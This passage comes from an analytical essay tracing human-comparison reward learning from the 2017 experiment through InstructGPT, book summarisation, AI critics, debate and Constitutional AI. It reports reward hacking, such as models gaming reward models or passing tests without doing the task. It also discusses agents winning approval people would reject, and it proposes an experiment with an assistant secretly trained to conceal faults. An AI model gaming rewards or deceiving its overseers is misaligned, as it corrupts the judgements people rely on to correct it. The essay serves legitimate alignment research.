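| Reward after the penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Reward after the penalty, β = 0.03 | 1.91 | 2.09 |

With the stronger penalty the sensible summary wins. With the weaker one the reward model's mistake gets through. In the long run, the best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

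ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

so an answer that the starting model would almost never give needs a very high score to become common. (A larger β here means that training changes the model less, the opposite of its meaning in Shapira and colleagues' formula for flattery.)

The penalty also keeps the model's answers varied. In the style tasks it was part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a test in which a program rewarded cheerful text, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

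Even with the penalty, training made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. A larger β only partly fixed this and also lowered the reward. Ouyang and colleagues got better results by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text.

#### Ranked lists

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Across 33,000 prompts, that gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, and the labeller reads each prompt only once.

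These comparisons carry less information than the same number of separate ones. If A ranks above B and B above C, A's place above C adds nothing new. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model memorised them in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

Ziegler's team had also tried asking labellers for scores from 1 to 10. The scores drifted during training as labellers got used to better output, as Christiano had predicted when he argued for comparisons.

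#### Labels in batches

The 2017 team collected labels continuously and thought this was essential. Ziegler and colleagues at first did the same, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. They also tried collecting all 60,000 labels on the original model's output. Labellers preferred summaries from the models trained with continuous labelling about 65 percent of the time on both kinds of text (the paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit). The labelling method made no difference on the style tasks. Most of the experiments were single runs, so part of the gap in summary preferences may be chance.

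The team gave up online feedback. The software was complicated, and a fault in any part stopped the whole run. Errors in the reward model were hard to track down while the policy was also changing. Worst of all, by the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's answers. The researchers partly blamed this for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copied text. They decided to work in batches instead, freezing the reward model while the policy trained and then collecting new labels on the policy's output.

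Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, and so did the InstructGPT team, though most of its comparisons were still of outputs from models trained only on demonstrations. InstructGPT's final policy therefore learned from a reward model trained on relatively little behaviour like the policy's own. In 2017, similar conditions had produced the Pong agent that rallied endlessly.

The drift penalty replaced much of the safeguard that fresh labels had provided. It keeps the policy close to behaviour that people have already judged, where the reward model is less likely to be badly wrong. But it discourages unusual answers whether they are excellent or bad, while a person can tell the difference. The penalty also has to be strong enough, since the 2020 summaries got worse when it was weak. ChatGPT's repeated rounds of ranking restored some of the original safeguard, though fresh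 labels came less often. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer labels with frequent updates, which suggests that the move to batches may also have wasted a good deal of human effort.

Dropping other parts of the 2017 design mattered less. InstructGPT used one reward model instead of three, so it could not choose questions based on disagreement between models, but that method had not clearly helped in 2017. Its published loss also has no term for ties and no allowance for random answers.

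### From few questions to satisfied customers

The papers' own statements show the aim shifting by degrees.

| Work | Stated aim | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, games and robots | Behaviour that a person prefers, with as few questions to that person as possible | The task's true score |
| 2019, style and summaries | Reinforcement learning that is practical and safe for real-world tasks | How often labellers preferred the model's text to other text |
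| 2020, summaries | Training objectives closer to the behaviour people care about | How often labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones |
| 2022, InstructGPT | Models that act in accordance with users' intentions | How often labellers preferred its answers to customers' prompts |

Part of Christiano and colleagues' goal was to keep the number of questions low. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues still compared results with 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 labels. By 2020 the researchers were spending thousands of hours on labels. They listed the expense as a limitation, but their aim was to show how good the summaries could become. An equally important change was in how researchers measured success. The 2017 agents had a true score hidden from them, so the researchers could tell when human judgement had led an agent astray. From 2019 on, human approval was both what the model trained on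 and the main test of whether training had worked. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge the results.

The clearest sign of a commercial purpose is in the InstructGPT labelling instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first during training when a customer asked for something harmful. In the final evaluation, labellers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because Ouyang and colleagues said this was what they really cared about. They said refusals would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. Labellers also had to guess what was helpful, because they weren't the customers and couldn't see what an answer was for.

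The researchers still wrote about the original purpose. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that amplification and debate require people and AI to communicate in language, and saw their work as a step towards both. Stiennon and colleagues said they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. The InstructGPT paper again described RLHF as a building block for proposals like amplification and debate. But these papers didn't test an overseer with AI help, and customers liking the product isn't evidence about whether such an overseer would work.

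### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now combine human comparisons with other sources of reward. For mathematics problems and computer programs, they can often reward a model automatically, for example when its final answer is right or its program passes the tests. This is a return to the programmed reward that the 2017 method was meant to replace, and it suits tasks whose goals are easy to write down. It also has the old weakness that a model can earn the reward without doing the task correctly, as happened in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

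AI systems also do some of the judging. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company's Claude models use a written statement of principles to produce training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses". For InstructGPT, contractors supplied the rankings. With Claude, people write the principles, and the model applies them to far more cases than any group of contractors could. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that it is for the main general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

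OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The company says a core reason for having it is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

Judges had written guidance before either document existed. The 2017 contractors had a brief description of each task, and InstructGPT's labellers had detailed instructions. The guidance now covers almost everything a model might do, and a model can read and apply it. That could save a great deal of human labour, but if the model misunderstands a principle, the mistake can enter thousands of rankings at once, with no contractor to notice it.

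People still help train commercial chatbots. The 2025 GPT-4o update drew on users' ratings, and companies continue to spend heavily on human data. Much of that money may go to demonstrations, expert critiques and tests of finished models, so the total is weak evidence of how much companies still rely on human comparisons.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of a leading model's training rests on human comparisons. The companies have not published how many comparisons people made and how many an AI made, how much weight each kind of reward carried, or how often people checked the AI's rankings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found them most secretive about training data, computing and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come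 from the questions and companies added to the index that year.

The 2017 experiment has much less influence on a model that learns mainly from automatic checks and AI rankings than on one that learns mainly from people's choices. In 2022 OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, that they ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, and that they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The same three figures for a leading model of 2026, with a matching set for its AI judges, would do much to show which kind of model it is.

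## Did amplification follow?

While Lowe's group brought the method into products, other researchers at OpenAI kept working towards the original aim of enabling a person to judge, with AI help, what no person could judge alone. They made progress later than Christiano had planned and only partly achieved the aim.

### The missed forecasts

Christiano's schedule allowed about 12 months from the June 2017 preprint for a language-model version of the experiment and 18 months for a first amplification prototype. Ziegler and colleagues published the language-model version after 27 months. The closest thing to the prototype, a system that summarises whole books, appeared after 51 months. Christiano's own judgement that he had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5 is consistent with both delays.

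Research schedules often slip this much, so the delay alone is weak evidence against the plan. Christiano's forecast about model size matters more. He had expected debate and task-splitting to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, the second-largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold. In 2023 he wrote that he had been off by about two orders of magnitude, which means the models would have to be larger than any GPT-3 model. Safety researchers had hoped to practise these methods on small models well before anyone depended on large ones. If the methods work only on models that companies are already selling, researchers have much less time to practise.

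### A first experiment without people

Christiano and colleagues published one amplification experiment on time, in October 2018, but it used neither language nor human judges. They trained a network on five kinds of puzzle. One involved a permutation, a rule that rearranges 64 items, and the network had to work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times.

A short program replaced the human expert. It could look up a single application of the rule and split longer questions into shorter ones. To find where an item lands after 20 steps, it used the network to find where the item lands after 10, then where the resulting item lands after 10 more. At first the network answered at random, so the program got only the shortest questions right, which it could answer by lookup. The network learned these answers, and the program could then use it to answer questions twice as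 long. The network learned those answers too, and the process continued up to 63 steps.

The researchers treated the program's decisions as scarce, as a person's would be. They trained a second network to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, and this network made most of those decisions. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training but used roughly twice as much computation per question.

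Like the reward model in 2017, the imitator stood in for an overseer who can't answer every query, and it kept learning from fresh queries as the main network changed. But nobody made comparisons and no network learned a reward. The main network copied the answers that the program and its helpers produced. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the amplification loop can be stable, but it does little to show that the loop needed the 2017 technique. Christiano and colleagues did suspect that many important applications would learn a reward from the amplified expert instead. They also acknowledged that their puzzles didn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

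### Summarising books in pieces

The book project used human labellers again. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reported that a labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Judging whole books would have taken over 50 times as much human time per answer as judging short passages, so the time spent on 100,000 labels for pieces of books would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

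A program cut each book into about 200 sections, and a model from the GPT-3 family summarised each one. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. They repeated this until one summary remained, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries.

This project reused nearly all of the 2017 system, as adapted for language models, with labellers choosing between two summaries. The difference was that, above the lowest level, labellers read the model's earlier summaries instead of the book. Using the model's earlier work to judge its later work is a modest form of amplification.

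For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15 percent scored a 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarized the request as a marriage proposal.

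The result for the assisted judgements is less encouraging than the overall scores. Wu and colleagues trained some models only to summarise the first dozen or so sections of each book and to combine those summaries into one. They trained other models on every level of summary. Training on the extra levels, where labellers depended most on the model's help, brought no improvement, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain the drop and did not rule out a bug. They noticed that labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. When an overseer gets bad help, their judgements become less reliable, and so does the model trained on them.

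The system also left out much of Christiano's plan. A fixed rule split the task, so nobody tested whether people could choose useful questions. Labellers judged each summary only against the text they were given, not the whole book, so those at higher levels treated mistakes from lower levels as correct. The team also never trained a single model to summarise a whole book directly, so the slow process never became the fast agent the plan called for.

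One side result supports the 2017 technique in particular. Stiennon and colleagues could not say whether labellers' time would have been better spent writing good summaries for the model to copy. Wu and colleagues tested this on single sections with a six-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture did clearly better, and each comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary. So once a model is fairly good, an hour of human work improves it more through comparisons than through examples to imitate. If this also holds for assisted judges, it gives amplification a reason to use a learned reward, which the 2018 puzzles did not.

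### Critics for the judge

Another way to help a judge is to point out flaws in the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to do this for short summaries that answered a question about a text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism was that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

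People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. Readers with the model's help also found the planted flaw 50 percent more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote better criticisms of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. This improvement matters for amplification because the assistant has to improve at least as fast as the system it helps to judge.

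The models learned to criticise by copying human examples, so this study also did not use reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Its closest link to the 2017 experiment is a score for whether a criticism was valid and helpful, which was learned from people's yes-or-no judgements. The software could use this score to pick the best of several criticisms.

Saunders and colleagues called their results a proof of concept. A longer list of flaws improves training only if it leads people to prefer the better answer more often, and a critic that finds fault with everything could distract them from the most important flaw. The researchers also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. A model may therefore have the information a judge needs but fail to state it.

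### Debate and recursive reward modeling

In debate, two AI systems are trained to win by defending different answers and exposing the weaknesses in each other's case, and a person chooses the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to spot when a capable opponent has an incentive to point it out. The person's verdict is a comparison, like a 2017 contractor's choice between two clips, but the judge sees a better-examined case than the contractors did. People could judge only a small fraction of the debates that training requires, so a reward model has to learn to predict their verdicts for the rest.

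Recursive reward modeling, in which each trained agent helps people judge the next, harder task, is even closer to the 2017 experiment, because every stage repeats the whole 2017 setup with its own reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes a method that depends on evaluating work being easier than doing it. This isn't true of a bare yes-or-no question, since checking the answer means working it out. The DeepMind researchers thought evaluation would again be easier if the agent also had to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

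In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said that debate, recursive reward modeling and amplification can each train an AI only on work that ultimately breaks down into pieces a person can do. Searching for a good answer breaks down easily, because many people can each try a few possibilities. Recalling the height of the Eiffel Tower doesn't break down this way. A model can give the figure because it was in the training data, but no series of simpler questions will produce it for a person who has never seen it.

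As a remedy, Christiano proposed that training also produce a reference manual for the overseers, containing facts that would otherwise stay inside the model. He doubted that a text could hold everything, because a model might have learned a simulation with a billion numbers, and a person who read those numbers still wouldn't know what they meant for anyone. By then he had decided that amplification, his own proposal for splitting tasks, would not be enough by itself. He had left OpenAI and moved from writing code to theory, largely to work on the gap between what a model has learned and what people can learn from it.

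### Is AI feedback amplification?

A simpler approach spread fastest. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model first criticises its own answer against a written principle, rewrites it and trains on the new version. A model then uses such a principle to pick the less harmful of two answers. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy trains on its scores. People compared answers only for helpfulness.

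The second stage of Constitutional AI is the 2017 system with a model replacing the contractor. This saves labour, but it produces a stronger overseer only if the model judges better than the contractor would have. People could have judged most questions about rude or dangerous chatbot answers unaided, so for that part of the work Constitutional AI only makes judging cheaper.

The first stage is closer to amplification. A model that criticises and rewrites its answers is slower than one that only answers, but the results are often better, and the fast model is then trained on them. Christiano and colleagues had argued that a team of copies needs to be only slightly better than a single copy to provide useful training. Saunders and colleagues found that large models could use their own criticisms to improve their summaries, though small ones could not. Christiano's broad definition of amplification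 covers models improving their own answers in this way, even with no person in the team.

But that definition leaves out his purpose for amplification, which was to get trustworthy judgements on questions that people can't settle. A model that criticises its own work can correct slips it can detect, but if it misinterprets the principle when answering, it will misinterpret it again when criticising. To serve his purpose, the process must correctly judge cases that careful people would get wrong. Fewer hours of paid labelling are not evidence that it does.

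### Copies of copies

Before any of these results appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, argued in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) that the process might not stay safe from one round to the next. A trained agent never matches its overseer exactly. In amplification, the next overseer relies on such agents, so the next agent is an imperfect copy of a team that already contains imperfect copies. Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that good intentions would survive both the training and the combining of agents.

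The amount lost depends on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky thought that an agent exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. An agent that merely passes for human in conversation might have any fault that people can't detect.

Ordinary mistakes could build up quickly. Suppose an agent answers the easiest questions correctly with probability p, and each harder question needs two correct answers from the level below. If mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy n levels up is p^(2ⁿ).

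| Accuracy on the easiest questions | One level up | Four levels up | Eight levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 97.5% |

In the 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the hardest permutation questions were four levels above those the program could answer alone. Accuracy fell slightly with each level, but the network still mastered the task. Puzzles with exact answers allow near-perfect accuracy at the lowest level, but summaries of novels do not. Wu and colleagues reported that full-book summaries scored clearly lower than summaries at any single stage, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text.

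Christiano accepted these losses of competence in his reply. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place" but wanted to ensure that a less able agent would still not work against people. This would require an overseer who is smarter than the agent and can see some of its reasoning, as well as ways to find the rare situations in which the agent would behave badly. He considered both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

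The reply is coherent, but it relies on methods that the puzzles, book summaries and written criticisms did not test. None of those tasks gave a model a chance to pursue its own aims at the overseer's expense, so they can't show whether good intentions last.

Yudkowsky's critique also applies to the 2017 experiment more directly. Amplification appealed to him because it used imitation, and an exact copy of a decent person would be decent too. He did not think the same of an agent that learns to maximise a person's approval, since a capable agent may find ways to win approval that the person would reject if they understood them. The 2017 method trains for approval. Christiano considered exact imitation implausible and had never relied on it, so he saw little loss in using a learned reward. For someone who shares Yudkowsky's view, a learned reward removes the best feature of the plan, and the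 hours of labelling it saves do not make up for that.

### Do assisted judges do better?

Amplification is worth the effort only if a person with AI help judges better than the same person alone. Apart from the criticism study, some of the clearest support comes from Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people who chatted with an unreliable AI model answered difficult test questions better than either the people or the model did alone. But those people were answering questions, and no model was being trained to win their approval. Help that works on a fixed set of questions may work less well once a model has learned which mistakes the helper misses.

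Ye and Benton's 2026 experiment suggests a way to get more use out of an assisted judge's verdicts, but it didn't test whether assistance improves the verdicts. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan still relied on assisted judges.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a laboratory trains its main models on judgments made by people with AI help. Companies have not published what share of their human judges see an AI's criticisms before choosing, or whether the criticisms improve their choices. Many contractors probably use AI tools to check facts and code, which helps somewhat, but this differs from a procedure in which each new model assists the people who train its successor.

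An experiment could test the whole sequence on one task, such as finding security faults in large programs. The researchers would plant the faults themselves so that they knew the right answers. People working alone should miss most of them. With help from the current model they should find more, and a reward model fitted to their choices should train a better fault-finder, which should help people find still more. If accuracy held up over several rounds, that would show that competence can grow faster than mistakes build up. To test intentions as well, the researchers could secretly train one assistant to conceal a certain kind of fault and see whether the people using it, and the models trained on their choices, ever recovered.

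The same experiment could show how much the 2017 method contributed. A second group would spend the same amount of human time on amplification by imitation, in which each new model copies what the assisted people wrote. If the models trained on choices did better, the 2017 experiment would have supplied something that amplification needed. If both groups did equally well, Christiano's first step may have been unnecessary, even if he was right about amplification.
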